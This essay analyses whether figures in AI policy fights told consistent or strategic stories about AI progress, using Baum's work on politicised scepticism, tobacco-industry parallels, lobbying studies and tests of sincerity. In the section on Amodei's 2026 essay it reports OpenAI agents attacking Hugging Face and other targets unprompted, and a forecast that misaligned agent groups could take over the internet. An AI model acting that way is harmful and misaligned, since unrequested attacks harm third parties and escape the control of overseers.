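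Schmidt (2025) was more guarded in his written evidence for the same hearing, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*. He wrote that "predicting the exact arrival of AGI is difficult" but that policymakers should not wait. He asked for a better electricity grid, "robust governance structures" and possibly rules on liability in extreme cases.

Schmidt kept to much the same forecast that summer. At a conference in Paris on July 9, he described a "San Francisco Consensus" that AI would transform every part of life within three to six years, and said he told governments they were not prepared (Sadki, 2025, *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*). A week later he predicted "specialized AI savants in every field within five years" (Fortune, 2025).

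These statements, made by one person over about four months, are compatible. The dates for human-level or transformative AI fall between 2028 and 2031, with superintelligence by about 2035. His electricity figures also barely changed. In April he expected data centres to need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, a total of 96, and in July he put the need at 92.

He changed what he asked for between March, when he was worried about a reckless race, and April, when he told Congress to win one. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can oppose a crash programme run by the government and still want American companies to finish first. But the committee heard much more about winning than about the dangers of racing. His written testimony called for talks with China about shared risks and warned that the dates he gave were hard to predict. His five-minute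 opening remarks included the dates but left out both of those points.

In July, Schmidt also said that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips". He meant that a shortage of power would hold AI back, and he concluded that the country should build more power capacity. Out of context, the remark could pass for a claim that AI is approaching a plateau, but plateau arguments usually involve a limit that money can't remove.

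Wang, who testified beside him, gave accounts that differ more sharply, partly because they covered different subjects. At a conference in November 2024 he said that "we've hit a wall on pre-training", as reported in Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. He was talking about one stage of training, on "huge amounts of internet data". Four months later he co-wrote Schmidt's paper about superintelligence getting out of control, which was about where AI as a whole was heading. Several new reasoning models had also come out over the winter.

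At the hearing, Wang asked for a national reserve of government data for use in government AI programmes, according to Akin Gump's *House E&C Convenes Hearing on the Future of AI Technology* (2025). This fits what he had said in November, since other kinds of data are worth more if developers have used up the data on the internet. The request also suited Scale AI, whose business was preparing training data. That interest is a good reason to check his claim, but he was consistent between November and the hearing.

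The heads of the leading AI developers are even less likely to change their account from one fight to the next, because they describe progress as fast to nearly everyone. Altman said "There is no wall" in 2024, and by July 2026 he was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity," as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The singularity is the point at which AI changes the world too quickly for people to foresee what comes next. Elon Musk used the same word, and Anthropic expected that its model Claude would soon be able to automate nearly all AI research. Like Nvidia, these companies would lose far more by claiming a plateau than they could gain by defeating one state law.

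### Meta's two voices

Wang now leads AI work at Meta, where two senior people described the future in ways that are hard to reconcile. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had compared AI unfavourably with a cat and opposed SB 1047. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was in sight.

LeCun and Zuckerberg seem simply to have disagreed about how close powerful AI was, so their statements don't show that Meta told legislators it was far off and investors it was close. LeCun had doubted for years that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and he said so to journalists, to researchers and on social media as well as during fights over legislation. Zuckerberg also wrote his letter most of a year after LeCun's remarks on SB 1047, long enough for new reasoning models to have influenced his view.

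Evidence of a reversal by Meta would have to come from the company's official statements. If Meta had formally told a legislature in 2025 that superintelligence was too distant to regulate, while telling shareholders that it was near enough to justify spending billions of dollars, the two statements together would probably count as evidence. LeCun's posts can't substitute for official statements. Meta did benefit from employing a famous scientist who thought the dangers were remote, but companies often employ people whose sincere opinions happen to be convenient.

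### Safety groups after a disappointment

Groups that want strict rules, by contrast, may be tempted to stress how fast AI is progressing while models are improving quickly, then ignore a disappointing release or find a new reason for urgency.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote that AI capabilities had advanced "at a breakneck pace" and that even greater ones would arrive during President Trump's term. GPT-5 disappointed many people five months later, but this one statement can't show whether the group changed its account of progress. The Center for AI Policy responded to the disappointments of November 2024, but it supposed that progress was slowing only for the sake of argument.

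The AI Futures Project comes closest to meeting the test. Its scenario *AI 2027* gave dates for when AI would take over AI research, and one of its creators later pushed them back. The speaker and the quantity were the same, and the old and new dates couldn't both be right. The case fails the test only because there was new evidence that the models of August 2025 had fallen short of the scenario. The change was also public, and it hurt the group's standing in the White House.

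In 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. That year is a policy target rather than a new forecast, and the proposal makes sense only if the group expects superintelligence to arrive sooner without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, soon revised one of his estimates again, according to the episode notes in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. This time it was his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan, which is a judgement about politics, not about how fast AI is improving.

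### Overhyped AI and lost jobs

Critics of the industry sometimes call AI overhyped in one dispute and warn in another that it will destroy jobs. Both claims can be true, since managers could replace staff with software that doesn't work. But a critic would be inconsistent if they told a court that models can't write a competent news story and then told a labour committee that models will write nearly all news stories within a year.

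There is no good example of a well-known critic contradicting their own account of AI progress from one fight to the next. The AI Now Institute's complaint about AGI hype would conflict with a warning about jobs only if the warning relied on AGI arriving soon, so the two don't show a contradiction.

In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody has any idea how to build machines too capable for people to control, and that making language models bigger "won't be nearly enough". He still thinks that trying to build such machines can do damage. He makes both claims in the same piece, so he can't be telling different audiences different things, and readers can see how he fits the claims together even if they disagree with either one.

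Andreessen's position on jobs is the reverse of the critics'. He helped write the statement with Microsoft that called AI the most consequential innovation in a generation, yet he told the podcast 20VC that "this entire labor displacement thing is 100% incorrect". The two claims can both be true, because the number of jobs depends on demand as well as on what machines can do. If AI halves the labour needed to make something, and the lower price leads customers to buy twice as much of it, employment stays the same.

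Andreessen's remark is harder to reconcile with another part of the Microsoft statement, which asked the government to support "workforce retraining". People who need retraining have presumably lost a job or expect to. But the remark and the request again concern different quantities, since some workers can lose their jobs while total employment holds up. Andreessen also wrote the statement with three other people.

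### Why honest accounts differ

A large organisation can contradict itself without anyone changing their mind. If ten people at a firm speak in public, a critic can compare 45 pairs of speakers and will probably find a contradiction. Andreessen Horowitz also publishes the views of guests, including two who were not speaking for the firm. The day before the founders' remarks about a ceiling, it published the podcast *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It* (Domingos and Casado, 2024), in which the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos predicted that reaching AGI would not take anything like a trillion dollars. Later, in the firm's *Is AI Slowing Down?*, the other guest, Nathan Labenz, called the title question the wrong one.

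What people are discussing also affects which facts they mention. Ramaswamy was answering a letter in which Senator Wiener said the bill would spare startups, so he wrote about how many models would cross the threshold. Andreessen and Horowitz were comparing products. A lawyer and an investor at the same firm could agree completely about AI and still say what those three said.

Advocates may also change their account because they have learned something new. By April 2026 Andreessen was discussing breakthroughs in reasoning, coding agents and self-improvement, according to the summary in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). Seventeen months earlier he had described a ceiling on capabilities, but the new reasoning models and coding tools were good reasons to change his mind. He still thought that both utopians and doomers expected change to come too quickly.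 He cited the "messy reality of 8 billion people", who may take years to change how they live and work even if the models improve every month.

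## How can a strategic claim be told from a sincere one?

Someone can give every audience the same account of AI progress and still do so for strategic reasons. Tobacco companies are the usual example, because they publicly cast doubt on research that their own studies had confirmed. In the 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered whether people might come to use doubt about superintelligence in the same way.

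### Two kinds of scepticism

Baum classifies public expressions of doubt by their purpose. Intellectual scepticism is meant to improve understanding of the question, while politicised scepticism is meant to do something else, such as defeat a bill or protect a budget. The same sentence can be either, and a speaker can have both aims at once. Baum took no side on whether superintelligence was coming, and he allowed that politicised scepticism might sometimes do good by preventing a harmful regulation.

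The best-documented kind protects a product that is profitable but risky. Tobacco companies developed the method in the 1950s, and other industries later used it to resist action on acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. The argument is short:

1. Scientists haven't settled whether the product is dangerous.
2. Governments shouldn't regulate a product until scientists have settled that.
3. So governments shouldn't regulate it yet.

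The second step lets a company delay regulation for as long as it can keep a scientific dispute going, even if it never wins. The company's audience is officials and the public, not scientists.

Baum also described strategic claims that protect a research field. AI researchers had lost funding before when their grand predictions failed. In 1973, for example, the critical Lighthill report led Britain's Science Research Council to slash its support for AI. A researcher who remembers such a collapse may play down superintelligence to keep expectations low, even without ties to a company.

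In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and sceptics rarely attacked the scholars they disagreed with. Only two of 45 projects trying to build AGI dismissed concerns about its risks. His corporate examples were Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg. Both had expressed doubts about superintelligence, and their companies had reason to avoid regulation.

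He nevertheless thought the tactic would work well if anyone tried it seriously. Most of the conditions he described now hold, including the availability of money. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

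| Baum's condition | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation threatens large profits | Holds: the EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models |
| Companies can pay for a major campaign | Holds |
| Sceptical experts exist outside the industry | Holds, though some, like Gary Marcus, want more regulation |
| Many leading experts would be subject to the restrictions | Holds: AI companies employ many of them |
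| Research can't easily settle the question | Partly holds: evaluators can test today's models but not future ones |
| The companies influence what the public reads | Holds for Google and Meta in particular |

Even so, the leading developers have not adopted a strategy of casting doubt on AI progress. Baum focused on the profits that regulation might threaten, but developers now have more to lose by discouraging investors. By 2025, Schmidt and Zuckerberg were both forecasting superintelligence.

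Baum also foresaw that other people could put honest scepticism to political use, which has proved the more relevant problem. The eight organisations that called SB 1047's dangers "entirely theoretical" cited research on what language models can't learn. The researchers may have wanted only to understand the models, but the coalition used their findings to argue for a veto.

### Is there an AI equivalent of the tobacco documents?

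*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts how tobacco and oil companies publicly played down risks they privately had evidence of. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the link between smoking and disease, while privately funding research that supported it. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer from Stanford had warned its secret task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

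The case against these companies needed both a record of what they believed and a public statement that contradicted it. The equivalent for a slowdown claim would be internal tests showing rapid progress and testimony from the same company that its models had stopped improving, but no such pair has become public.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out thousands of pages of internal documents, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*. They included Brockman's diary, in which he wrote about aspiring to $1 billion and called the company's nonprofit mission "a lie", as The Next Web reported. Any gap the diary shows between private and public statements concerns money and the company's legal form, not how fast AI was improving.

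An early email that OpenAI has published does concern progress. Its writer admitted that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas" and that the team was doing "pretty badly with language". OpenAI is now known for public confidence, so this private doubt is the reverse of the tobacco pattern. The email would be evidence of deception only if OpenAI had been telling the public something different at the time, because any confidence it expressed years later could reflect what it had learned in between.

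A more recent case is slightly closer to the tobacco pattern. Anthropic told investors that it might soon cross a threshold for faster research. If Ajeya Cotra's reading of METR's assessment is right, the company had already crossed it and would have understated its own progress. But METR's evidence was not decisive, and a company can be cautious in a securities filing without intending to mislead.

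The leading AI companies have also responded to regulation differently from tobacco companies. Tobacco companies resisted strong health warnings, including the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have put on cigarette packets. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI on the same day. The California report expressly declined to assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies, and added that only time would show whether the AI companies' actions matched their public commitments.

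Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely, and accuse managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). As in the tobacco industry, insiders know about a danger that outsiders can't examine. But the heads of both companies also warn about the danger in public, so they and their staff disagree mainly over what to do about it.

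The lack of incriminating documents is weak evidence of honesty so far. Tobacco companies began their public campaign in 1954 and reached their main legal settlement in 1998. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company is hiding such a document, and a 20% chance that a hidden document would have come out by now. Hearing of none should lower the 30% only to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

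More documents are likely to emerge. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect lawyers in the coming AI court cases to have a "historic paper trail" to draw on.

### When alarm is strategic

Baum noticed that AI companies could also express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental work. Forecasts of rapid progress can serve other purposes too, such as raising money or getting a law passed. James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published by the magazine Noema in December 2025, makes the case that they do. A lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, he reasons roughly as follows:

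1. The people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it.
2. Their warnings attract investment, because ordinary measures of business success seem unimportant beside humanity's last invention.
3. The warnings also make these companies look like indispensable guardians, which weakens democratic control.
4. Meanwhile, lawmakers neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under automated surveillance.
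5. So the public should treat the forecast as a strategy for gaining power.

O'Sullivan points out that for decades people have predicted human-level AI within about 20 years. He thinks such a date is close enough to justify investment and far enough away to put off accountability. He also argues that donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have paid for much of the research and policy work on superintelligence, and that this funding draws young researchers to the subject.

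O'Sullivan's most concrete evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. The episode shows how much power investors and employees had, but it is weaker evidence of what any of them believed, since someone who feared superintelligence might still have wanted Altman in charge of building it.

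O'Sullivan's own history of the idea weakens his account of the motives behind it. He traces it to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s and to an internet subculture of the 1980s and 1990s, none of whom were selling chatbots. Profit therefore can't explain why those people believed the idea, though it may explain why it spread. The 2023 survey of AI researchers also showed that forecast dates have moved closer.

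There is also a tension in what he thinks companies gain. He says that their role as guardians requires minimal regulation, but complains that American, British and European governments responded to the alarm with duties or official bodies aimed at the most powerful models. If companies raised the alarm to avoid regulation, the plan partly backfired. They may instead have wanted regulation that suited them. Ringer (2026) made that accusation in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, after the companies' warnings of September 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also raised the question of what they had to gain.

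*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Giving up a job is better evidence of sincerity than giving a speech, but this resignation is much weaker evidence of what the executives who stayed believe.

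Sincere and strategic people can also support the same rule. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted to ban alcohol sales on moral grounds and the smugglers who profited from such bans. The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI, arguing that sincere campaigners persuade lawmakers to focus on potential harms and that large companies then shape the resulting rules to raise their rivals' costs. R Street is not neutral, since it opposed SB 1047. Its argument also applies to opponents of regulation, because sincere believers in free markets can help companies that simply want no rules.

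### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study from 2024, looked for signs of regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that puts private interests above the public's. They held 17 interviews in January and February of that year with experts from government, research and civil society, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which methods of influence mattered most:

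| Method | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by steering which risks lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influencing academics, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Using the status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |
| Overwhelming officials with information | 1 |

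Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, the motive that critics of alarm about AI often suspect. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

Wei and colleagues also noted, citing press reports, that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. This is the study's best evidence of insincerity, but it concerns what companies wanted from lawmakers. A company could hide its opposition to a bill and still be honest about how fast its models were improving.

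A former congressional staff member said that companies can back people whose sincere convictions "happen to line up with theirs". A company can, for instance, fund a professorship for someone who already agrees with it. Because the professor is sincere, checking whether they believe what they say won't reveal the company's strategy. It may be more useful to ask who chose to promote the professor's views, and whose views got no money.

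Seventeen interviews can show which methods experts notice, but not how often companies use them. Abeba Birhane, who had signed the open letter against von der Leyen's forecast, analysed 100 news articles with six co-authors and recorded 249 instances of methods that can lead to capture. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that served to justify capture, and they sorted these arguments into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all the articles) and that it is needless red tape (15%). Appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12%.

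None of the 11 groups covered claims that AI progress was slowing. The closest, "first innovation, then regulation", rests on the assumptions that AI moves faster than the law and that regulators should wait until the technology matures. The list of methods also includes "hyping technologies", or promoting AI's abilities without good evidence, so the researchers were looking for exaggeration as well as attempts to play down risks.

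This finding fits the disputes in California and Europe, where cost and competitiveness mattered more than any plateau. But the sample could easily have missed slowdown claims. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from three periods around AI summits, the last ending in March 2025. Those periods leave out the end of the fight over SB 1047, the disappointing reports of November 2024 and the launch of GPT-5. The coding also relied heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 cases they identified no method in common until they discussed it.

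American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Individuals were the only group that cited fewer sources than businesses.

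The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as an earlier study of public health had found, but they found no reliable difference. 38 organisations of various kinds produced 55% of all self-citations. The results gave little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through written comments alone, though companies also have other channels, such as private meetings.

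Tran and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy, and they suggest these calls may be a way of delaying regulation. A company that wants decisions based on evidence could supply more of it. But the number of sources in a comment is a poor measure of sincerity, because an engineer who knows a great deal about a model may cite nothing, and an advocate can cite 50 studies selectively.

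### Tests of sincerity

Private statements are valuable because the speaker has less reason to say things for effect, but they still have an audience. Several of OpenAI's early emails went to Musk, who was funding the organisation, so the writers had reason to make their work sound promising. A diary may record a passing mood, and lawyers quote the passages that help their side.

Investments are harder to fake, but they don't reveal a forecast directly. Suppose an investor thinks there is only a 30% chance that AI will keep improving quickly. If a stake in an AI company would return five times its cost in that case and nothing otherwise, its expected return is

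0.3 × 5 = 1.5

times the cost. The investor can sincerely expect a slowdown and still buy the stake. This is one reason why Andreessen Horowitz's large AI portfolio doesn't show that its founders were insincere when they described a ceiling on capabilities. Nor does heavy spending on data centres prove that a company expects better models, because it may only expect more customers for the ones it has.

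Bets are a more direct test of whether someone believes their own claim. Someone who is 80% sure that progress will slow should be willing to risk $300 to win $100, since the average result is a gain of $20 (0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300). Refusing such a bet is a reason to suspect that the person is less sure than they claim, but they may also dislike gambling, distrust the other party or disagree about how to measure progress. A billionaire could accept the bet just for the publicity. Bets are also little use for testing belief in human extinction, because no one could collect the winnings if it happened.

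An easier test is to ask what would prove the claim wrong. A sceptic in late 2025, for instance, could have said that a model with a time horizon of 16 hours by the following summer would refute the idea of a plateau. This test suits Baum's definition particularly well, since a person who wants to understand the question should care about the answer. The test also applies to people who predict an imminent take-off, who can say what they expect to see by a certain date and what they would conclude if it didn't happen.

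People can get around this test by naming something that will almost certainly never happen, or by finding an excuse when it does. An honest expert may also hesitate to tie a complicated view to one number. And an advocate can give up a forecast while still supporting the same policy, as the Center for AI Policy's statement allowed, so it helps to ask separately what would change the person's mind about the law.

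### Why motive doesn't settle the truth

A motive affects how much a person's word is worth as evidence. Suppose an AI executive would predict rapid progress with 90% probability if it was coming, and with 60% probability if it wasn't, because the prediction helps to raise money. Hearing the prediction should multiply a listener's odds by

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

A listener who started at 50% should move to 60%. If the executive would make the prediction whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 50%. The motive makes the prediction useless as evidence, but it doesn't make rapid progress less likely.

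A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose the head of a chipmaker would have a 20% chance of admitting to a plateau in AI progress if there was one, and only a 1% chance if there wasn't. The admission would multiply the odds of a plateau by 20, raising a listener's estimate from 50% to about 95%.

Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for the facts, as in November 2024, when unnamed insiders described disappointing models that nobody else could test. They matter much less when independent evaluators can publish results. Medical studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the finding in 1964, long before lawsuits exposed documents showing what the tobacco companies had known. Those documents proved the deception and helped make the companies pay for it, but they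 were not needed to show that cigarettes were dangerous.

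## Did positions change when models kept improving?

Diaries and bets can suggest what a person believes about AI progress. Their response when that belief turns out to be wrong can help show whether it was the reason for their position on a policy. If someone says they oppose a law because AI is slowing down, and they oppose it just as firmly after AI speeds up, the slowdown was probably not their reason.

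The test has limits, because people can honestly keep a position after one of their reasons for it fails. They may have had other reasons all along, or the new evidence may have given them another. Their position may still be reasonable, but the failed claim no longer supports it.

Progress in 2026 was evidence against slowdown claims. In about a year, the leading models went from completing software tasks that take people five hours to completing tasks that take a week. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, found that his own figures for the end of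 2026 were too low.

### David Sacks, a year later

David Sacks is a useful case because he kept returning to the same question. After GPT-5's launch, he said the doomers' narratives were wrong, but he also praised the progress and conceded that the race could change. By July 2026 he had given up the title of AI czar, though he still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* sets out his response:

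1. For the first time, a Chinese model has come top of this coding ranking, and it is at or near the frontier on other tests.
2. America is "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release.
3. Other countries won't follow American rules.
4. So the rules could lose America the race.

Sacks recommended light regulation in both 2025 and 2026, although his reaction to rival models being close in capability changed. In 2025 it reassured him that no take-off was under way, but in 2026 it worried him because the company catching up was Chinese.

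Sacks's new argument is much stronger if progress is fast. If models had reached a ceiling, a delay of a few months would do America little harm, since China could catch up but go no further. Sacks kept the same policy while moving from saying that AI was less alarming than people feared to an argument in which every month counted.

Kimi K3 is weak evidence for the fourth step. Moonshot caught up while America had no federal law requiring approval of new models, so such a law can't have been the cause. Sacks could reply that slowing down is riskier for a country with a small lead than for one with a large lead. That is a fair point, but its importance depends on how long approval would take.

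In August, Sacks wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks predicted it would create long queues for testing and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Sacks also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through rules that only it could easily meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

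Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the burden of regulation. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. But neither example addresses the queues for approval, because a restaurant doesn't fall behind a foreign rival while it waits for an inspector, and a labelling rule needn't delay a model's release.

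Sacks also wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize". By then the two men agreed that AI was very powerful but disagreed about who should control it. Sacks had already named an alliance of corporate and state power as his worst fear in 2025. That fear outlasted his reassurance about take-off, so it is more likely to be his real reason. Explaining how a regulator could avoid favouring large companies would probably do more to persuade him than more evidence of AI progress.

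### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Even someone who expected progress to stall could have signed, since the tools would go unused if it did.

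Amodei asked for more on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Since about the summer, AI has been improving much faster, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.
2. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.
3. In 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that was equally misaligned might be able to take over the internet.
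4. Researchers can learn how to prevent this by studying today's models, if they have time.
5. So companies must slow the pace at which models improve.

The fourth step, the linking premise, explains how Amodei changed his mind. He writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. On this account, there is now a reason to slow down because the models have improved. His forecast is unusually easy to check because the 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027.

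He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI did the same, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

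Amodei hopes the plan will gain "even an extra year or two", but he also says that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models are less than a year behind in cyber capability. Unless China joins in or falls further behind, the lead looks too short for that, and Kimi K3 makes the problem worse. This is the strongest part of Sacks's case against pacing, and Amodei accepts its premise.

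Other company heads backed Amodei within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Altman said on X that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". Berkowitz presents Musk's support as a surprise, although he had signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause.

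### Why the opponents said no

President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day as the work of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). On September 14 he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't understand. He and Sacks said the companies could slow down without a law.

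Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a national AI regulator and had already told Trump privately that losing "even a month" could put the lead over China at risk.

The main arguments depend on the pace of AI in different ways:

| Argument against new federal rules | Who made it | What it assumes about pace |
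|---|---|---|
| China would overtake America | Trump, Sacks, Zuckerberg | Progress is fast enough for short delays to matter |
| AI companies want rules that shut out rivals | Sacks | Nothing |
| Approval would mean queues and expense | Sacks | Little, though waiting costs more when models improve quickly |
| Companies can slow themselves down | Sacks, Johnson | Nothing |
| Congress doesn't yet know what to do | Johnson | Nothing |
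| The predicted disasters won't happen | Trump | Perhaps that AI will fall short of the companies' forecasts |

Only the last argument resembles a slowdown claim, but Trump said AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The leading opponents in Washington had almost entirely stopped claiming that progress was slowing. Those who still made the claim were mainly commentators, such as Naam, who compared forecasts with office work, and Marcus, who by then was writing more about investment.

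Some senators gave reasons for inaction that concerned Congress itself and did not depend on how fast AI was improving. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes the Republican Rick Scott, who listed other things Congress had failed to do and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The Democrat Mark Warner said that Congress never acted until it had "a holy heck moment".

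Each side could accuse the other of self-interest. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Refusing wouldn't prove that, because a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and may lose customers to less careful rivals. It can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to go first.

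The opponents also had money at stake, since their companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each called the White House to oppose regulation, and that a proposed federal oversight body then disappeared from the agenda. It dates the calls to about the same week as Musk's post agreeing with Amodei. Musk may have wanted slower progress without a new regulator, but Amodei's plan relies on governments to hold companies to it.

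Cal Newport argues from the limits of current AI, and he thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence. He dismisses the idea that models will design better versions of themselves as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. In his view, the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, removed its restrictions and let many copies loose. He compares this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid a crash.

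Newport and Trump both reject the most extreme warnings, but they want opposite policies. Newport thinks someone should intervene against the companies, which he considers reckless, and that slowing down a few language-model developers would leave the rest of AI research free to continue. His argument about self-improvement is his weakest, because an old idea can still come true and companies can measure whether AI speeds up research.

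### Is AI speeding up its own research?

By autumn, this question had largely replaced the plateau as the main factual dispute about the pace of AI progress. The companies' own figures seemed to conflict. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

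In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Those estimates relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month.

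These figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because a share of the work is not a rate of progress. Suppose that writing code takes a fifth of the time in a research project and that AI does it ten times as fast. The project now takes

0.8 + 0.2 / 10 = 0.82

of the original time, so research goes only about 1.2 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. A company can therefore hand almost all its programming to AI and see little change in its overall progress.

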